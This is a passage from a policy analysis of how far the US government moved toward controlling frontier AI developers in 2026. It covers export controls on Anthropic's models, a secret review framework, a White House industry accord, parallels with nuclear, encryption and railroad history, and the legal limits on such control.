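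The essay responds with a comparison to software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison weakens Commerce's case but doesn't defeat it, because the rule has no such written exclusion for an AI model's answers.

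Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling. The weights are the clearest fit, since they are the technology itself, but controlling them would affect only employees with access to them. Dangerous answers, such as a working attack on a bank's software, might also qualify, because the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. That argument would support a ban on some answers, but a ban on all use by foreigners also depends on the claim that Anthropic's filters don't work, which is the point the two sides disputed.

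The order's geographic scope is another weakness. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, while the Harvard Law Review essay finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain". On these arguments, Commerce had a strong legal case for restricting the weights but a weak one for restricting ordinary chat.

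The Treasury's sanctions powers would have been no easier to use. They already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute that grants them forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block. Commerce thus kept a legal theory that it had used once and that no court had ruled on.

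### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody could read

On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities, and at their request it began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, began a post about the decision with "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

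OpenAI had called the limited launch a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design one, and they finished by the 1 August deadline. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to end confusion about frontier rules, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

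Developers outside that meeting had good reason to object, because a laboratory that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it, or plan a launch around a review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the document. Officials could have kept the hacking benchmark secret and published the rest, including the deadlines and the rules on what the government may do with a model.

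Companies have since used the process. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the experience "productive". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying that the review wasn't compulsory, but "we of course did it." According to CBS News, neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

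The reviews may also affect which other governments see a model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their September models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested Astra before its public release, so the policy seems to delay foreign access rather than bar it. Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open.

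CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, has moved closer to the president. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* cites two former officials who told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. The government has renamed the body CAISSI to match Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". It has no permanent director, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury its findings to suit the industry. Others hope it will gain influence and money.

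Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who carried out the June order, lost that job in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* names Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as his successor. Because the review rules are unpublished, Davies could tighten or relax the reviews without the public seeing any change.

### The September accord

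On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It contains four layers of control, all either inside the companies or paid for by them. Infosecurity Magazine lists these as technical controls on each model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

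The government has no part in any of the four. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and specifies no common testing method. The companies will develop standards together. An auditor that a company hires and pays may hesitate to fail it, which is a reason to doubt the accord as safety policy. But letting companies choose their auditors is also a reason not to read the accord as the state taking control, because a state that wanted the final say would probably have kept that choice for itself.

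The accord could still lead to firmer powers. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a sentence saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the arrangement and adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks its public promise. Cato objects that the signatories never settled when the government may step in, on what grounds and with which tools. Companies that signed in September knew no more than before about what would prompt another June letter.

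FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. He is also a vice chair of Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is looking at how to hold AI companies liable under existing laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the investigation will compel documents and testimony from executives. This kind of consumer law applies to any industry, so using it against AI companies is ordinary enforcement unless officials start demanding changes to particular models in return for closing a case.

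Task force members met the six companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep its models out of systems they shouldn't enter. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a softer commitment for the board committees, which "will aim to" meet by the same day. The dates will make it easy to see who complies, and officials' treatment of a company that misses one will be better evidence of how the accord works than its wording is.

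### Voluntary, or licensed in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without a statute, because officials set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and approve the date of its public release. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence but thinks that together they do. Transformer's article, published on the weekend of the June letter, similarly argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

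The order of events supports Conner. Officials asked Anthropic to hold back a model, it refused, and Commerce stopped the release. Two weeks later they asked OpenAI, which agreed to a limited launch it didn't want. Altman's annoyance makes it unlikely that OpenAI would have chosen the limited launch without the request.

OpenAI may not have acted out of fear. It sells to the Pentagon and may have wanted to please a customer, or it may have thought that officials had a valid concern about a model with strong hacking abilities. Developers also limit releases voluntarily, as Anthropic did in September when it launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners.

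The administration can point to the clause against mandatory licensing, the cut from 90 days to 30 and an accord that leaves companies to police themselves. Commerce also lifted the June controls without a court order. If officials wanted a general power over releases, they passed up several chances to claim one openly.

The best evidence against Conner's view would be a case in which a company released a covered model without a review and faced no consequences. Outsiders may never see such a case, because they don't know which models the framework covers and companies don't have to say whether they took part. This secrecy makes it hard for the administration to prove its own claim.

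Another explanation is that the June letter was aimed at Anthropic and not at frontier models in general. Hegseth celebrated it publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Egan thought the choice of Anthropic was bound to raise suspicion, and that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance. But a request from officials also slowed OpenAI, a company on much better terms with them. That makes a grudge against Anthropic less likely to be the whole explanation, and a general wish to control releases more likely.

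Conner accepts that another administration might have acted as this one did against Mythos, and that a president may need a way to temporarily stop a dangerous model, but worries about who could abuse an unwritten power. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. This example is hypothetical, but nothing in Executive Order 14409 would prevent it.

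Anthropic's position is close to Conner's. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow flaw would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress will have to write proper standards if the federal government intends to switch models on and off.

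A licence in law would also normally protect a product until the agency followed a set procedure to withdraw it. Companies lack that protection now. Fable 5 had gone through official review, and Commerce stopped it anyway. The informal system can therefore be harsher on companies than the licensing that the administration rejects.

### The six tests

| Test | Pentagon designation | June export letter | Testing framework | September accord |
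|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse without penalty? | No, the label was the penalty | No | Officially yes | Yes, though the FTC might punish a broken promise |
| Does the power apply before training? | No | No | No, before release | No, companies monitor their own training |
| Does the state keep weights or direct chips? | No | No | No sign of it, but the text is secret | No |
| Are the criteria published and equal? | The statute is public, but only Anthropic got the label | No | No | Published, but companies write the standards |
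| Can a court review decisions? | Yes, two courts ruled | Yes, though Commerce withdrew it first | The order creates no rights to enforce | There is no official decision to review |
| Does the power expire? | No | No date, but it lasted 18 days | No | No |

Two refusals became public, and the government penalized the company after each. Both were by Anthropic, which turned down the Pentagon's terms and then the request to withhold Fable 5. Two cases don't show a fixed rule. If officials punished only half of all refusals, and decided each case separately, two refusals would still both bring penalties one time in four. Senior officials had also quarrelled with Anthropic in public, so a refusal by Google or OpenAI would be far more informative.

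The powers the US government used in 2026 all applied to finished models. Under the June order, developers can ask officials whether a model still in development will count as covered, but they can keep training without an answer.

The published evidence on the third test, weights and chips, also points against capture.

The government does worst on publishing its criteria and applying them equally. Anthropic said that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, and no other developer is known to have received a letter like Lutnick's. The threshold for review depends on a classified benchmark. Keeping a benchmark secret can be reasonable, but the framework is secret too, so a company has nothing to check a decision against.

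Courts reviewed the government's actions, but slowly. The California judge ruled 178 days after Hegseth's formal determination and the D.C. Circuit 206 days after it, while the June controls lasted 18 days. A judge can order a temporary halt sooner, but a company with a product offline may still settle with officials first. The appeals court's broad reading of the procurement law also suggests that even completed review may not restrain the government much.

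The June controls are the only measure the government has chosen to end. The surviving Pentagon designation continues until a court or the department changes it, and neither the executive order nor the accord has an end date.

### Control over training, weights and chips

The government reached the third of the five levels of control, where the state can block, and used that power for 18 days. To reach the fourth, where the state allocates, it would need power over training, weights or computing. The executive order, the June letters and the accord give officials no such power over American developers. This assessment rests on what is publicly known. The framework and the full text of the CAISI agreements remain unpublished and could change it.

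The Pentagon came closest to controlling training in February, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude without its restrictions. Carrying out the threat would have let officials decide how a company shaped its model. Instead, they chose a label that pushed the company away, which suggests that they cared more about the terms of use than about directing its research.

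The June letter also affected development, though by accident. For two weeks, foreign researchers at Anthropic could not use the company's best models, and developers rely on such models to build the next ones. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting rule of this kind would make it difficult for American laboratories to employ foreign talent. It would also give Commerce some say over who works on frontier AI.

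The D.C. Circuit case bears on government access to weights. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for government work, called ClaudeGov in the court record. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate this version after deployment. If Anthropic couldn't alter the deployed copy, the Pentagon may have had a good deal of practical control over it. But the Pentagon got the model by contract, with Anthropic's restrictions still in force, and it responded to the dispute by removing the model, whereas a state trying to collect weights would have tried to keep it.

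In November 2026, a Commerce Department rule on chips formally rescinded the Biden-era requirement for a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. The same rule tightened control over chips abroad, but no public measure that year limited how many chips a developer could use in the United States.

CAISSI's budget is also too small to train frontier models. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for 100,000 chips, that would pay for about two days of a 90-day training run. A government project to train frontier models would need far more money, most likely from the Pentagon or the Energy Department.

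## Where did similar signs lead in nuclear energy and encryption?

The United States once owned nearly all nuclear technology through the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons laboratories later passed to the Energy Department. This monopoly began in wartime and loosened in 1954. In the 1990s, officials tried to keep control of encryption and failed. In 1917, the president took over the railroads, and Congress later gave them back.

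| Episode | What an observer could have seen early | What followed | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly, 1942–1954 | Physicists stopped publishing on fission | State ownership of the plants and the material | War, and plants built with public money |
| Nuclear licensing, from 1954 | Officials asked Congress to allow private reactors | Private reactors under licence | Fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union |
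| Encryption, 1991–2000 | A Senate bill wanted officials to be able to read any message | Government-held keys, then retreat | Foreign competition and industry lobbying |
| Railroads, 1916–1920 | An army spending act contained a takeover power | 26 months of federal operation, then return | War, and then peace |

### The nuclear monopoly

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a secret bomb project. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding results in 1940, before the army took charge. AI companies also publish little about how they train their best models, but they have commercial reasons for this, so their silence is much weaker evidence of state control.

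The bomb project cost about $2 billion, and contractors such as DuPont built and ran its plants with public money. By the end of the war, the U.S. government already owned the means of making enriched uranium and plutonium, the "fissionable" materials used in bombs. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned this into a peacetime monopoly. It made a five-member civilian commission the sole owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every facility that could produce a bomb's worth of it within a reasonable time. The government had to compensate previous owners, who could sometimes keep the material in their possession but no longer owned it. Controls on uranium ore were looser. A miner could own it but needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground.

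The Act made all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power secret unless the commission decided that publication was safe. A physicist's own discovery could therefore be secret before any official had seen it. Anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors had 60 days to file a full description of anything useful for producing fissionable material. This requirement resembled algorithm registration, but Congress went further and abolished patents on inventions that had no other use.

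The Act provided for licences for peaceful uses, but no licence could permit an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A uranium reactor turns some of its fuel into plutonium, so a private company could not run one to sell electricity. For other uses, the commission had to report to Congress and wait 90 days before issuing a licence, and it could revoke the licence at any time.

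An observer applying the six tests in 1946 would have had little doubt about the result. The state kept the material, refusal was a crime, and the Act had no end date. Its opening section listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims, so its ownership clauses were a much better guide to state control than its statement of purpose.

### How licensing loosened it

Fear of the Soviet Union had helped to create the monopoly and also helped to end it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, find that the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in the early 1950s, but that officials worried Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and win prestige and allies. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* adds that extreme secrecy lost its purpose once the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device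 in August 1953.

Signs of the change appeared in advance. The commission had set up five teams of two companies each to study nuclear power. Two years later, Time magazine reported, the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, asked Congress to let private companies own reactors. Companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress unless it relaxed the secrecy rules.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors and gave them access to much of the technical data. To get a construction permit, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely. It then needed a separate licence to load fuel and start operating. The Atomic Energy Commission knowingly let companies build plants before anyone had answered every safety question, because it thought waiting would hold the technology back. A government could license frontier AI in the same way, with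 one approval before training and another before release.

The state gave up control gradually. It still owned the nuclear fuel, which it lent to the companies, until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. But the companies had gained some protection against officials, because courts could review licensing decisions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

A licence can be a sign of more state control or less, depending on the rules it replaces. The nuclear licences introduced in 1954 replaced a ban, so they gave companies a right they had lacked. American AI companies can already train models without permission, so a licence requirement would restrict them. If a state ever moved all frontier training into a government project, a later licensing law would be evidence that it was giving up some control.

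Few companies were quick to use their new right. By August 1955 five companies or groups had announced plans for nuclear plants, two of them without government help. Others held back because nuclear plants would cost far more than fossil-fuel plants and might have accidents. The commission offered subsidies and waived its fuel charges for seven years. Two Democrats in Congress wanted it to build six pilot plants itself, but their 1956 bill narrowly failed. In 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability for accidents.

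The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety at the same time, which put it at risk of regulatory capture. Walker and Wellock judge that one agency could not do both. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a new type of reactor in Michigan, and the commission granted the permit even though its own expert safety committee had reservations. An AI licensing agency that also had to keep the United States ahead of China would face similar pressure.

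### Keys for the government

Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it. Governments kept the best methods largely to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. The US government still classed encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a State Department licence. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that in 1994 officials refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits.

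Key length was a numerical threshold, like the FLOP thresholds for AI. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² and 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶

A machine that tried a billion keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for every 56-bit key. Keys short enough to export kept out casual eavesdroppers but not American intelligence agencies. Many companies couldn't afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans too. Keys also became easier to break as technology improved. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to break a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government let companies export 56-bit products without a licence.

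The first sign of a push for wider government control over encryption came in January 1991, when Senator Joe Biden added a passage to an anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. The bill didn't advance. In 1992 the FBI argued in a classified report for banning encryption that police could not decode.

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. To prevent abuse, the designers split each key into two parts. The Treasury would hold one and NIST, now CAISI's parent agency, would hold the other. Police with legal authority to listen would need both.

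Key escrow is the closest precedent for a state that holds model weights, and some of the objections to it apply to weights too. Diffie complained that escrow made users rely on a third party to protect their keys, which his invention had made unnecessary. A government store of weights would add a similar risk of theft. But the state would gain much more from weights, because a Clipper key opened only one customer's calls. Splitting the key between two agencies would also be a weaker safeguard for weights, because once the agencies had decrypted them together, either could keep an unencrypted copy and no longer need the other.

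Clipper was officially voluntary, but the government promised to buy large numbers of devices containing the chip and hoped the market would follow. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, but the government made the system a federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and block government access by trying false values until one passed the system's check.

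Officials dropped the chip but kept the idea of escrow, offering to let companies export stronger encryption if government-approved private bodies held the keys. From October 1996 a company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to build key recovery, a renamed form of escrow, into later ones. Licences lasted six months, and a company could lose its licence if it made too little progress. Eleven companies formed an alliance to develop key recovery products, and more than 50 eventually joined.

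The government was therefore using export licences to change the design of products that Americans also bought, which is the kind of domestic condition to watch for in licences for AI chips. By January 2000 it had given up key escrow and nearly all its limits on exports. Its success had reasonably seemed close at the end of 1996, when it controlled exports, had a plan for access to private messages and had the cooperation of dozens of companies.

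### Why control of encryption failed

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials said he needed a licence for the source code, a paper about it and instructions in plain English, though they later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Patel struck down the Commerce rules too in August 1997. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she suspended her order two weeks later so that the government could appeal.

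On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), upheld Patel by two votes to one. Commerce could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the majority thought this standard was so vague that it hardly limited officials. Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. In September, however, an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Two weeks before, the White House had announced that it would remove almost all limits on exporting retail encryption, and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

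Other judges disagreed with Patel. The State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. A Washington judge dismissed his challenge in March 1996 as a political question.

The news outlet SAN (2026) credits Patel's first ruling with pushing Clinton to act in 1996. That is doubtful, because the new rules still required licences, and Patel considered them even less friendly to speech than the old ones. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption, recalled that policy papers for senior officials and the president never mentioned the lawsuits. Richard George, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), thought the rulings were the main reason for the government's retreat. The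 interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and both sides had reputations to defend.

Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive factor was the American industry's fear of losing foreign customers. In 1993 a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market, against 133 American ones. By 1999, according to Kehl and colleagues, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold them. A 1998 study estimated that export controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Microsoft led the lobbying, and a bill to lift most controls gained 258 sponsors in the House, a majority.

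The industry's argument may have been weaker than it sounded. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer until 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined it closely and that customers might have bought a system that kept the keys in their own countries. But the European Commission and most members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, wouldn't support key escrow. If other countries allowed encryption without escrow, customers who distrusted the American system could buy elsewhere.

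Software was also easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread around the world after its release in 1991, and the government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Several people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought PGP did not worry policymakers because it was too difficult for most people to use. The greater problem for officials was that the knowledge behind such programs was public, so foreign companies could build good products of their own.

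The controls weakened security even after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, which by then took only hours to break.

### The railroads, taken and returned

In an army spending act of August 1916, Congress gave the president the power to take over transport systems in wartime. That December, President Woodrow Wilson asked for authority to draft train crews as well. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and railroad executives set up a voluntary board to coordinate traffic. The board could not prevent severe congestion, and on 26 December Wilson ordered a takeover of the railroads that began two days later.

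The United States Railroad Administration, at first under Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, ran the railroads for 26 months. It routed traffic, set wages and introduced standard designs for locomotives and wagons. This was the highest of the five levels of control, although shareholders still owned the companies. A law of March 1918 guaranteed the companies an annual payment based on their earlier profits and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of the peace treaty.

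After the war, some people, including the rail unions, wanted to keep the railroads in public hands, but Congress voted to return them on 1 March 1920. The owners had stayed in existence and wanted their property back. The law already set a time limit on government control, so supporters of public ownership needed to win a new vote to extend it. Whether a law has an expiry date may therefore be a more important test after a takeover than before one.

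The 1920 law that returned the railroads to private operation also gave their existing regulator more power than before over their rates, mergers and borrowing. Someone tracking only who owned or operated the lines would have missed this change.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear, 1946 | Nuclear, 1954 | Encryption, 1990s | Railroads, 1917 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Contractors in state-owned plants | A few utilities and manufacturers | Hundreds, many of them abroad | Hundreds | A few leading developers and chip suppliers |
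| Ease of copying | Material hard, knowledge easier | The same, with rivals abroad | Almost free | Impossible | Chips hard, weights easy |
| War or peace | Just after a world war | Cold War | Peace | World war | Rivalry with China |
| Dependence on state money | Almost total | Partial, through subsidies and lent fuel | Low | Guaranteed payments during the takeover | Low for the leading companies |
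| Court rulings | No early test of secrecy | Courts could review licences | Divided, with no final verdict in Bernstein's case | Supreme Court upheld federal rate-setting | Divided over the Pentagon's label, none on the June letter |

The takeovers of nuclear energy and the railroads both came during or just after a world war, when officials could argue that the country had no time for negotiation. War alone was not enough, since the United States did not take over most of its railroads for any length of time during the Second World War. In both cases the state also had an obvious practical reason to take charge. It had paid for the nuclear plants, and the railroads' voluntary board had failed to clear the tracks.

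Advanced AI chips are scarce and easy to count, as enriched uranium was in 1946. The main difference is ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took very little from private companies because they owned so little, whereas companies such as Google and Meta have paid for their own clusters and would fight to keep them or demand enormous compensation. Frontier AI would be more like nuclear energy in 1946 if the government paid for the next generation of clusters.

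Nuclear secrecy is a poorer model for AI. In 1979 the US government obtained a temporary court order to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had put together from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Researchers have published far more about training AI models than anyone had published about nuclear bombs by 1946, so making AI research secret by default would mainly protect new discoveries.

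Model weights are much more like encryption software, since nobody can recall them once they are published. Open models from China and elsewhere also give customers an alternative, as foreign encryption did. But a good encryption program could stay useful for years without any large computer, while a published model soon falls behind newer ones, which take many chips to train. The leading closed models also run on their developers' servers, so a developer can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas nobody could switch off PGP because it ran on users' own computers.

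A state would therefore probably find it easier to keep control of training and hosted models than of published weights. The politics also look less favourable to the companies than they did in the 1990s. In 1993, 26 of the largest computer companies joined privacy groups in criticizing the Clipper plan. Baker thinks that Silicon Valley and the privacy movement usually win when they work together. In 2026 the AI companies are divided, and Anthropic has proposed a law that would let a court halt a dangerous model.

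SAN also notes that the White House started with strict controls on encryption and loosened them, but started with loose controls on AI and tightened them. Bernstein's case may not help AI developers much, since courts haven't yet decided whether model weights count as speech.

Like railroads, frontier data centres are large, fixed and impossible to hide. The railroads' voluntary board is also roughly comparable to the White House accord of September 2026, under which companies police themselves. The board lost its authority when it failed at a task that everyone could see. The accord could lose its authority too, after a serious AI accident or in a war in which the armed forces ran short of computing power. A government that took over data centres would also have to keep the engineers, as the Railroad Administration had to keep train crews, but AI researchers could leave for other countries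 more easily than railway workers could.

These cases also show that a sign of what a state wants is weaker evidence of what it will get. The Clipper chip was strong evidence that officials wanted access to private messages, but they never got it on the scale they planned. Success also depends on copying, foreign rivals and money, so a likelihood ratio for whether a state wants control can't be used unchanged to predict whether it will get it.

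Four episodes chosen for their fame cannot give a base rate for how often such signs lead to state control. The state took control in two of them, but even if the four had been picked at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. The selection is also skewed, since all four are American, two concern the same industry, and historians rarely write about an agency that asked for reports and then did nothing more. An observer can use the cases to decide which conditions to check, but has to choose a starting probability without them.

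## What legal and practical limits could stop a state short of control?

At the end of 1996, American officials seemed close to controlling encryption, but about three years later they had given up. A government seeking control of frontier AI could also fail, because it needs legal authority, money, skilled people and companies that can't easily resist. Some of these limits are much stronger than others, and observers can often see one weakening before the state takes advantage of it.

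| Limit | Evidence that it is holding | Evidence that it is giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Congress must grant the power | A court strikes down an order for lack of authority | Congress passes a licensing law, or a court accepts an old law as enough |
| Freedom of speech | A court treats model weights as speech | An appeals court treats them as machine instructions |
| Compensation for property | An owner wins payment for copied weights | Congress makes handing over weights a condition of selling a model |
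| Review by judges | Judges test a security claim against the record | Judges accept the claim because it concerns security |
| Agency capacity | Tests finish late or don't happen | A large appropriation, a recruitment drive, a classified computing site |
| Staff | Resignations delay the next model | Employees protest but stay |
| Moving abroad | A developer trains its best model in another country | Officials require a licence to send weights abroad |

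### Authority from Congress

An executive order directs federal agencies, but it binds companies only where Congress has already given the executive that power. Four weeks before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let a president make developers submit their models for vetting. They considered the Defense Production Act, the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block foreign transactions in an emergency. They thought none was a secure basis, so they recommended a voluntary test period.

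The order was voluntary. But Ball and Frazier's shortlist left out export control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Officials blocked two models even though they had no general power to vet models.

Courts enforce limits on agency authority partly through the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, the Supreme Court expects Congress to have granted it clearly, not in a vague phrase in an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. A national licence for training runs would very probably count as a major question, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to create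 one.

The major questions doctrine is less reliable when officials cite a foreign threat. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that it shouldn't apply to national security or foreign policy. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs Trump imposed under IEEPA, but Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* distinguishes that case because tariffs are taxes, while blocking an export is an outright restriction.

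Seizing a company would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorized it. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has refused.

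If Congress voted down a training licence, a president who later imposed one by order would be in a weak legal position. But most AI bills lapse without a vote, and a court would infer little from that.

Even under a new law, agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments, and Mark and Scher doubt that this process can keep pace with AI. Commerce took eleven months just to propose a detailed rule under President Biden's 2023 reporting order. It can act faster under export law because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual comment period and most ordinary court review. If officials began using export or emergency powers to write rules for AI inside the United States, this limit would be weakening.

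Congress has also lost a way to shield a regulator from the president's control. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court ruling, had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal, but in mid-2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that it was gone. A president could now direct an AI licensing commission much more easily, even if the law creating it said it was independent.

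### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are most suspicious of a "prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens. A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech. A licence for training runs is easier to defend because it regulates the use of chips.

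Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and compare a model to a skyscraper, whose appearance may express something while its lift shafts do not. Engineers write, read and discuss training algorithms but don't discuss a trillion weights one by one, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms. Their comparison of weights with object code relies partly on an opinion in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case that the Ninth Circuit later withdrew.

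An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expression and therefore a form of "pure speech" themselves. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to tailor the restriction narrowly. A rule against publishing a model that could help design a pathogen might pass, but a licence requirement for every large model would be much harder to justify.

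Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives a reason to doubt the "pure speech" argument. ChatGPT may say Paul is the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI thinks so, so it is odd to treat the answer as one person's message to another. Some AI laws could still be unconstitutional, according to the essay.

Users have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, even though the case for protecting the foreign senders was weak. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the advocacy group TechFreedom, relies on this right to receive information and on a company's right to make editorial choices. Mark and Scher also think the text people produce with a model is probably protected. A government would therefore be on weaker legal ground if it dictated a chatbot's political answers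 than if it restricted a file of weights.

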